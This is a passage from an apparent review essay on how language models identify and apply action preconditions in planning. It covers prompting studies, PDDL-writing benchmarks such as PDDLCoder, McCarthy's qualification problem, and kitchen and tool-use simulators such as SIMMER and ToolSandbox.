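The facts included the car's location in the driveway, so missing information about the starting state was not the main obstacle. The routine, borrowed from job interviews, required the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Writing down the goal seems to help because it can bring the precondition into the text before the model chooses an action.

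The benefit did not hold in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), reports that the same short prompt produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials. When the routine was placed within the more than 60 lines of instructions for a real interview-coaching product, it produced the right answer in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

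Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one trial, the model recommended walking, worked through the routine, noticed that the car had to be there and then recommended driving. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test the long prompt without those instructions. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the routine, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

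In both studies, driving was always right. An instruction that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored 100% too.

The prompting results from SaliTrap have the same gap. Wu and colleagues tested three short warnings on two models, and each warning raised the share of traps avoided by 18 to 31 percentage points. The most effective one, which told the model to check first whether the tools and conditions met the task's basic requirements, raised the share from 26% to 57% for GLM-5.1 and from 13% to 43% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test cannot show whether the warnings also make models reject possible requests.

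With that warning, GLM-5.1 carried out the task without objection in only 0.4% of cases, but still failed to avoid 43% of the traps. The warning evidently led the model to detect far more problems than it acted on.

Li and colleagues tested prompts on their matched pairs, where a model can't raise its score just by being more cautious across the board. They gave four models three kinds of instruction: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction gave a statistically reliable improvement. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its paired score by 0.04.

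Listing the necessary conditions barely reduced how often GPT-5.4 missed a precondition. All of the model's misses in CORE-100 were on presence questions, which it got wrong about half the time. Overall, it missed about 8% of the preconditions that applied. Listing conditions lowered that rate by only 0.4 percentage points, while the model applied absent preconditions 5 points more often.

A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, did more harm. With it, DeepSeek R1 applied a precondition where there was none in about 43% of cases, up from 12%, and its paired score fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on the questions with a precondition hardly changed, so a test made up only of those questions would not have shown the decline.

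Li and colleagues suggest that the prompting gains in HOB largely vanish under paired scoring, but their own figures for GPT-5.4 are more mixed. Listing conditions raised the share of HOB questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 72% to 82% when a precondition applied, and from 59% to 71% when it did not. A general shift towards caution would have lowered the second figure, so the gain may be real for open advice even though it did not appear in CORE-100's two-option format. For Llama 4 Scout, the overall gain was misleading, because the same prompt raised its overall score by 7 points but lowered its score on questions with a precondition from 67% to 57%.

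Grading can introduce the same confusion. In a separate check, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from CORE-100 and told it which precondition each scenario tested. When the edit had removed that precondition, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, so the results do not show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would handle unstated preconditions.

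### Asking for the preconditions directly

A different approach is to have the model write down an action's preconditions and effects before planning starts. A person can then inspect the list, and a conventional planner can use it.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, tried this with cooking, where most steps depend on earlier ones. They had GPT-4 (2023) write more than two thousand cooking plans of about 20 steps each, with the preconditions and effects of every step. GPT-4 also removed steps that had little connection to the others. The researchers then trained two copies of a much smaller model, FLAN-T5-large, on the resulting plans, one to predict preconditions and the other to predict effects.

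Human judges accepted 77% of the preconditions and 70% of the effects that the small models predicted. They accepted 93% of GPT-4's own examples, so the lower figures are weak evidence of what GPT-4 knew. Each percentage comes from only 30 samples. The 95% intervals are about 59% to 88% for preconditions and 52% to 83% for effects, so the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the full system could classify actions as possible or impossible in a given state. It was right 81.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. The labels came from GPT-4's plans, so this score measures agreement with GPT-4 more than accuracy about what is possible in a real kitchen. Human judges accepted 63% of the system's predictions of the next state.

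Judges asked whether a list of preconditions looks reasonable are also better at catching a wrong precondition than a missing one. They can see that an oven need not be hot before someone chops an onion, but they have to think of a missing requirement themselves. There is no complete list to compare against, because real actions have an open-ended number of preconditions, which is known as the qualification problem.

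### Omitted and superfluous preconditions

The two kinds of error affect a planner in opposite ways. Let pre(a) be the true preconditions of action a and pre′(a) the preconditions the model wrote, and suppose the rest of the domain is correct.

- **Omitted preconditions:** if pre′(a) is missing a member of pre(a), the planner may consider the action applicable when it is not. It can then produce a plan that fails when someone carries it out. Every plan that would really work remains available to the planner.
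- **Superfluous preconditions:** if pre′(a) contains everything in pre(a) and something more, then pre′(a) ⊆ s implies pre(a) ⊆ s. Every plan that the planner finds will work, but it may find only a longer plan, or none at all.

Recommending a walk to the car wash when someone wants their car washed corresponds to omitting the precondition that the car must be there, while if they only want a gift card, recommending a drive corresponds to adding that precondition unnecessarily.

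Errors in the rest of the domain can produce the same symptoms. A missing delete effect leaves a false fact in the planner's state, so an impossible action may look possible. A missing add effect can hide a plan that would work, and so can a fact left out of the starting state, since a planner treats every unlisted fact as false. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models write problem files instead of action rules. The paper gives the example of a delivery task that omits the link between two locations, so the truck cannot move and the planner finds no solution.

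When a planner finds no solution, a language model can sometimes explain why. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) describes a robot that has to heat soup in a microwave. After the researchers removed the action that switches the microwave on, the planner could report only that the task had no solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) identified the precondition that no action could satisfy and proposed the missing action. This is a single demonstration on a deliberately introduced fault, so it does not show how often the model would succeed.

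### Building whole domains from prose

Larger tests, such as *Text2World* (2025), which covers hundreds of domains, require models to turn a description into a PDDL domain. Reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning did best on *Text2World*, but even the best model showed limited ability. The benchmark gives models descriptions of the facts each domain uses, and it assesses the domains they write without carrying out a plan in the intended world.

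*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents NL-pddlgym, a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains that gives the model less help and checks the outcome more directly. The model receives a short description, the action names, the objects, the starting situation and the goal. It has to work out which facts to represent and what each action requires and changes. A planner then solves the resulting problem, and a simulator runs the plan under the true rules, which the model never sees.

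The same researchers built PDDLCoder, an agent that writes PDDL files, runs a syntax checker and a planner on them, and revises them. It can also make a separate call to a language model to review the finished plan. This reviewer receives the prose description and the plan but not the PDDL.

The next table shows results on 106 test problems. All methods used DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026), once per problem. Laule and colleagues adapted NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, two earlier methods for writing PDDL, for the comparison. In the last row, the model wrote the plan itself with chain-of-thought prompting.

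| Method | Unusable PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 (68.9%) |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Direct planning | | | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

Direct planning beat both earlier methods. A planner finds correct solutions to the problem it receives, but this is little use if the model has written the wrong rules or produced files that the planner cannot read.

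The middle columns are a rough guide to the kind of error, because an omitted precondition tends to produce a plan that fails, while a superfluous one can leave the planner with no plan. Without the review, 28 plans failed and only two problems had no plan, which suggests that omissions were far more common than superfluous preconditions. But some failures may come from missing delete effects, or from the step that translates a plan into the simulator's actions, which broke about 2% of correct plans in a separate check. Because the simulator accepts any plan that works, a superfluous precondition that only makes a plan longer isn't recorded. CORE-100's removed preconditions catch this kind of error, but NL-pddlgym has nothing equivalent.

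In the Ring and Peg test domain, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour, and several rings can share a peg. The description does not say that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another. Models often left this precondition out, and the planner then produced plans that pulled out a lower ring.

PDDLCoder solved 12 of the 30 Ring and Peg problems without the review and 28 with it. The reviewer could recognise the impossible move in a concrete plan, and the agent then corrected the rule that had allowed it. Reviews were much less useful for the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested. There, a critic judged one action at a time and often shared the agent's uncertainty about the state. In NL-pddlgym, the description gives the whole starting situation, and the reviewer sees the whole plan.

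When DeepSeek V4 Flash planned directly, it solved 29 of the same 30 problems. It nearly always moved the rings in a workable order, but often failed to write down the rule that made the order necessary. Xie and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-4, which could state preconditions but did not reliably apply them in its plans. A model's ability to list preconditions therefore does not reliably predict whether its plans will respect them, and plans that respect preconditions do not reliably show that the model can list them.

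Writing the rules helped where there was more to keep track of. In Satellite, which involves pointing instruments and taking images, PDDLCoder solved 94% of the problems and direct planning solved 56%. However, only the Ring and Peg domain was new. Satellite, Hanoi and Elevator are standard domains, so the model may have remembered their preconditions from training.

The results also depend heavily on the model. PDDLCoder solved 61% of the problems with Gemma 4 31B (2026), 53% with GPT-OSS-120B (2025) and none with Llama 4 Scout (2025), which rarely produced PDDL that the planner could read.

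Whether an extra step is superfluous can depend on something that nobody has stated. In another of Bachner and Gamliel's examples, a robot has to fetch a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two conventional planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an eighth step, closing the fridge. This step is unnecessary by the formal definition, because no later action requires a closed fridge and the goal does not mention one, but most people who asked for a beer would want the robot to close the fridge.

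## What formal tests can show about open-world plans

The designers of a formal domain guarantee four things that no one guarantees in a real kitchen. Making tea with an electric kettle shows what is lost without each guarantee.

Formal tests specify every rule. Boiling water in a kettle might have two preconditions, that the kettle contains water and that it is plugged in, and the water boils whenever both hold. In a real kitchen, both can hold and the water may still stay cold because a fuse has blown.

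Formal tests also name every object. Three blocks, a table and a hand give exactly 18 actions, so a request to list every applicable action has one right answer. Open-world problems have no complete list of options. Someone with a broken kettle can, for example, heat the water in a saucepan or borrow a neighbour's kettle.

In formal tests, the state is fully visible and any fact not listed is false. In an open world, a person looking at a closed metal kettle doesn't know whether it holds water, so the plan needs a step that only gathers information, such as lifting the kettle. The online agents in the 2026 tests mostly skipped such steps.

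Finally, each action in the formal tests has deterministic effects, so progression leads to exactly one next state. In the open world, pouring boiling water into a cold glass may fill the glass or crack it. If each of ten steps has two possible outcomes, a plan can unfold in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and one fixed sequence of actions may not work for all of them.

### The qualification problem

Complete rules are the hardest of these guarantees to do without. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) tried to state a rule for crossing a river by boat. The rule says that if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, the boat travels to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. This is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. Adding those two conditions does not make the rule complete, because a critic can always think of another,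 such as McCarthy's example of a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by cow dung dropped by a passing hawk.

No finite list covers everything that could prevent an action, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) gave the example of a rowboat, whose oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. He wrote that a rule with many such conditions becomes almost impossible to apply and is still incomplete.

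The best-known example of the qualification problem is a car that will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Thielscher (2001), in *The Qualification Problem*, credits the example to McCarthy, citing a 1988 paper by Ginsberg and Smith, although McCarthy used boats to explain the problem in 1977 and 1980. Inspecting the tailpipe doesn't help much, because many other things can stop a car and somebody could push a potato in while the driver walks round to the door. If "no potato" were an ordinary precondition, a driver would have to check the tailpipe before concluding that the car would start.

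People get by because they assume that nothing unusual is wrong until they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy's remedy was to write the rule as "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it" and to add a form of reasoning called circumscription, which conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. In the notation used for formal domains, the reasoner concludes that action a will work if

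pre(a) ⊆ s, and the known facts imply no obstacle to a.

In open-world planning, new facts can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, a reasoner who learns that the boat has a leak has to withdraw the conclusion that it can cross.

Even this kind of reasoning needs some knowledge of causes. In Thielscher's example, a robot can glue a block to the table, and a stuck block counts as an abnormality. A program that assumes as few abnormalities as possible cannot predict that the glue will hold, because two outcomes contain one abnormality each. In the first, the gluing works and the block is stuck. In the second, the gluing fails for no reason and the robot can still move the block. Thielscher's solution is to assume away abnormalities that have no cause, which leaves only the first outcome.

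### Puzzles and real rivers

McCarthy used a well-known puzzle to show the assumptions behind a formal problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In the usual formal version, a state is just the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The task is to get from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings.

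McCarthy then imagined an annoying solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, the solver suggests a helicopter, and when shown the eleven crossings, objects that the boat might leak. The puzzle's text rules out none of this. Puzzle solvers conventionally assume that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text mentions or common knowledge implies, but at a real river this assumption is only a hypothesis.

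A PDDL benchmark makes the puzzle convention part of its format, and this limits what even a perfect applicability score can mean. Let L be the event that all listed preconditions of an action hold, and U the event that nothing unlisted prevents it. If every listed precondition is a real requirement, then

P(the action works) = P(L) × P(U | L).

A model with a perfect score can always tell whether L is true. In a formal domain, P(U | L) is 1 by definition, so the test cannot measure how well the model judges that probability. For most everyday actions P(U | L) is close to 1, but small risks add up. If each of 25 steps has an independent 1% chance of meeting an unlisted obstacle, the plan has only a 78% chance of meeting none.

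A model's judgment that an action will fail is therefore more likely to hold in the real world than its judgment that an action will succeed. An empty kettle will not boil water in any kitchen, whatever other conditions the test leaves out.

### The case for formal tests and the case against

One advantage of formal tests is that their answers are certain. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that in more realistic tests of agents, a script often checks only the final outcome. An agent may fail because it misread the screen, because the interface is fragile or because it lacked some knowledge, none of which is a failure of planning. It may also succeed after taking a step it should never have taken. In formal tests, researchers can use a validator to check every step, and questions about a single skill to tell which skill is weak.

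Open-world planning also needs that skill. Someone who knows that a kettle needs water must still notice when pouring four cups has emptied it. Kokel and colleagues cite a travel-planning test in which more than 30% of the failed plans by GPT-4 Turbo (2024) got stuck in a loop of invalid actions, which the model repeated even after receiving feedback that they were invalid.

However, the designers of formal tests have already done the hardest part, which is turning the situation into a formal description. McCarthy said he was concerned not with how to search for the crossings but with how a reader gets from the English text to the three numbers. That step requires knowing, for example, that rowing across a river does not change how many missionaries there are. The car-wash studies also support this, since the weaker models made far fewer mistakes once the researchers stated the hidden precondition.

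Much of the disagreement disappears when high and low scores are considered separately. An open-world planner has to supply the preconditions, check them, and find a sequence of actions that satisfies them. Applicability questions that give the complete rules test only whether a model can check preconditions. A high score is good evidence that the model will notice when a listed precondition fails, at least in states about as large as those in the test. It doesn't show whether the model would think of a precondition that isn't listed.

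If a test really measures precondition checking, a low score is a bad sign for any planner that has to check preconditions for itself. Several low scores, however, probably reflect output limits, miscounted steps or all-or-nothing grading of long lists. Even a real weakness may do little harm when the environment reports mistakes. For example, someone who pulls at a locked door learns at once that it is locked and can look for the key. Poor checking is more dangerous when a mistake produces no error message or when nobody can undo it.

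### Do better answers lead to better plans?

Kokel and colleagues ran their fine-tuned Granite-code 8B and, for comparison, Llama 3 70B on PlanBench to check whether scores on their ACPBench questions track the ability to write plans. The ACPBench averages below cover four-choice questions in all 13 domains. The fine-tuned model's average is calculated from its separate averages for familiar and new domains.

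| Model (2024) | ACPBench average | PlanBench Blocksworld (600 problems) | PlanBench Logistics (285 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-code 8B | 29% | 24 | 14 |
| Granite-code 8B, trained on ACPBench | about 85% | 44 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 57 | 14 |

If the PlanBench scores are counts of solved problems, the improvement in Blocksworld is probably real, but the gap between 44 and 57 could be due to chance. Either way, the trained model clearly outperformed Llama on the questions but not in writing plans.

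Kokel and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to a different task, but only the Blocksworld half supports that. The result also comes from a model trained specifically on one kind of question, so it may not hold for models that reached similar scores through general training. To find out, researchers need scores on both kinds of test from many models.

### Household simulators

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 models on household tasks in two simulators. The 338 tasks in VirtualHome take an average of about nine steps, and the 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR take about 15. Six of the models also took ACPBench, which allows a rough comparison:

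| Model (2024) | ACPBench four-choice average | Executable plans, BEHAVIOR | Executable plans, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 53% | 81% |
| o1-mini | 75% | 65% | 76% |
| o1-preview | 87% | 91% | 73% |

The models rank in almost the same order on ACPBench and BEHAVIOR, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation between ACPBench and VirtualHome is 0.60, which could easily be chance with six models. o1-preview accounts for much of the difference, and its trouble in VirtualHome had little to do with preconditions. The simulator could not parse 6.6% of its plans, and another 11.5% used objects or actions that did not exist.

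This is modest evidence that scores on formal questions predict whether household plans will be executable. It is not evidence that one skill causes the other, because generally stronger models tend to do better at both.

The most common fault in the BEHAVIOR plans was a missing step, which caused 36% of GPT-4o's plans and 6% of o1-preview's to fail. Models tried to take things out of closed containers, or forgot that a seated person must stand up before walking. They also overlooked conditions that people rarely mention. For example, when the task was to serve a meal, every model set the goal of having the chicken on the table rather than on a plate.

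In a separate task, the models had to write the preconditions and effects of each action themselves, and Li, Zhao and colleagues compared these with rules written by people. The score was

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's items that are correct and R is the share of the correct items that the model included. A model that gives two of three true preconditions and adds one false one has P = R = ⅔, so F₁ is also 67%. The best scores were 49% in VirtualHome, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), and 70% in BEHAVIOR, by o1-preview.

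These figures support the complaint that formal tests skip the hardest part, but they probably exaggerate the problem. On relations such as holding an object, o1-preview scored 84% in BEHAVIOR and 12% in VirtualHome. The model is unlikely to understand holding in only one simulator, so much of the gap must come from how each set of rules was worded. The tests also count a sensible precondition as an error if the human authors left it out.

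A second measure, whether a planner could find any plan using the model's rules, was misleading in the opposite direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) had an F₁ of only 34% in VirtualHome, yet the planner found plans for 92% of the tasks using its rules, more than with any other model's. Missing preconditions make plans easier to find, but those plans may not work in the simulator.

All these models are now old. Researchers still use *Embodied Agent Interface*, but *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tests only two small models, OpenPangu-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on that benchmark's VirtualHome tasks. The better one completed 36% of the action-sequencing tasks, which doesn't show what leading models can do.

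### Kitchen plans that run and still go wrong

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested newer models on 100 cooking tasks that need about 25 steps each. The prompt listed every object and the preconditions and effects of every action. A program then carried out each plan and checked for two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is a precondition violation or a reference to something that doesn't exist. A latent failure violates no precondition but spoils the result. For example, if a robot slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds but the salad is contaminated.

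| Model, tested in March 2026 | Plans with no failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 17% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), low reasoning effort | 13% | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 11% | 85% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 1% | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 1% | 99% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0% | 99% | 52% |

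The most frequent immediate failures came from ignoring the robot's physical limits, especially the rule, stated in the prompt, that it can hold only one object at a time. So even in a kitchen, many failures involved what formal tests measure. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4's result would mean that about 95% of its steps had no immediate failures. GPT-5 had already written valid plans of more than 200 steps in 2025, which suggests that the low reasoning effort limited GPT-5.4's performance.

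The share of plans without any failure rose from 13% to 54% for GPT-5.4 and from 11% to 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 when a longer prompt instructed the models to track the state before each action, check the preconditions and look for hazards. Lu, Zhang and Zhang credit the prompt, but they also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude. The comparison is cleaner for the models whose settings did not change. Among these, DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1% to 26% and Gemini 3 Flash from 17% to 24%, while the other two did not improve on this measure.

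The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the two halves of the prompt separately. This is the most direct evidence on whether better checking of listed preconditions also prevents failures that no listed precondition covers:

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| With state tracking | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| With safety checks | 1.57 | 0.55 |
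| With both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

State tracking, the skill that formal tests reward, removed about 60% of the immediate failures and none of the latent ones. The safety checks halved the latent failures, but they named some of the hazards, including the shared cutting board. The result therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 would have thought of those hazards if told only to be careful.

*SIMMER* also shows that poor checking matters when the simulator doesn't report a failure. With ReAct, GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and got feedback whenever an action was impossible. Its immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose to 1.98 because the simulator didn't report them and the extra actions created more chances for contamination. Only 10% of these plans were free of failures, slightly fewer than when GPT-5.4 planned without feedback.

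### Tools with hidden settings

Software has unlisted preconditions too. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone with 34 tools, some of which work only with certain settings. Sending a message requires cellular service, and turning on cellular service requires low-battery mode to be off. The user only asks the assistant to send a message, and the assistant discovers the problem when a tool returns an error.

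If the rules were written out, this would be a very easy planning problem with a three-step solution: turn off low-battery mode, turn on cellular service, and send the message. Without them, the model has to interpret the error, find the setting responsible, and remember the original request while dealing with a second error. Models often lost track of the unfinished steps and repeated the same mistakes.

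On tasks with such dependencies, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 84.0 out of 100, Claude 3 Opus (2024) 74.5 and GPT-4 (January 2024 version) 69.2. These scores are averages that give partial credit for reaching a series of milestones, so they don't measure the share of tasks completed. Two smaller models outscored larger models from the same developer. Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) scored 84.5, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) scored 82.6, ahead of GPT-4.

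Lu, Holleis and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tended to make several calls at once, even when one depended on another. A model that turns on cellular service and sends a message at the same time may well be able to state that the message needs a signal, but it sends the message before the service is on. A validator that checks actions in order would reveal this mistake, but a question about the preconditions of sending a message would not.

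*ToolSandbox* also includes tasks that are impossible because a necessary tool is missing. GPT-4o scored 42 on these and Mistral 7B (2024) scored 77, mainly because it rarely called any tools. Newer models are not always better at this. In a similar test in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) refused such requests less often than GPT-4o did.

In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, GPT-5 mini (2025) rarely ended with an invalid plan, but it did not have to discover a tool's rules. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) gives agents incomplete documentation for tools used in general function calls, chess and long searches for information, so they have to learn how the tools behave by using them.

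### Removing one guarantee at a time

Kitchens and phones differ from Blocksworld in many ways at once, so a lower score there does not reveal which difference caused it. A more informative test would start from a formal domain and remove a single guarantee. For preconditions, designers can vary whether the description states one and whether a model is likely to know it already:

| | Stated in the description | Left out |
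|---|---|---|
| **Familiar precondition** | Can the model check it? | Can the model supply it? |
| **Unfamiliar precondition** | Does the model follow the text over habit? | Can the model learn it from a failed attempt? |

Most formal tests belong in the top left. To test whether a model can supply a familiar precondition, designers would delete it from the description but keep it in the validator. If v is the share of valid plans, the cost of the deletion is

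v(complete description) − v(description with the precondition deleted).

ACPBench Hard comes close to testing whether models can supply unstated preconditions, though not by design. Its English descriptions omit some preconditions, and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) was better at listing applicable actions when it also had the PDDL files. A test designed for this purpose would delete one precondition at a time and use only those that people can reliably guess, since failing to supply an arbitrary rule would prove nothing. It would also need matching tasks in which the precondition does not apply, because paired scoring has shown that a generally cautious model can easily appear to understand preconditions.

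Adding an unfamiliar precondition tests whether a model relies on a remembered plan. Suppose a ferry may sail only after its horn has sounded, and sounding the horn is an extra action. A model that recites a remembered Ferry plan will fail at the first crossing. ActionReasoningBench has a similar design, with added rules about stable and painted blocks, but those rules introduce indirect effects, not preconditions. The dirty beds in the Hospital domain are a closer match, but the published results for them cover only non-reasoning models.

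When preconditions are both unfamiliar and unstated, a model needs to be able to try actions and see what happens. *OpaqueToolsBench* and *ToolSandbox* both let a model do this, although common sense helps with many of the hidden settings in *ToolSandbox*. The useful measure is how many failed attempts a model needs before it stops making the same mistake.

Researchers have begun to remove the other guarantees. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) runs Blocksworld through tool calls and includes conditions in which the agent cannot see the full state. Sun and colleagues include broken tools, whose effects an agent cannot rely on, and irrelevant tools, which it should ignore. They report weak results across the 12 models they tested when such tools were present.

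Thielscher's glue example could be used to test default reasoning itself. The rules of Blocksworld do not mention glue. A designer could add one sentence to a problem, saying either that block A is glued to the table or that block A is red. Only the first should change the plan. To pass, a model would have to treat the listed preconditions as sufficient only until it learns of an obstacle, as McCarthy thought people do.

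All of these tests still need an answer key, and the key is a finite list too. *SIMMER* can detect a contaminated salad because its designers wrote a rule about contamination, but it will pass any plan whose only hazard is one they did not think of. One way to estimate what the key misses is to carry out a sample of the passing plans in real kitchens. The share that fail would measure how often a plan passes the formal test but fails because of something not in the key.
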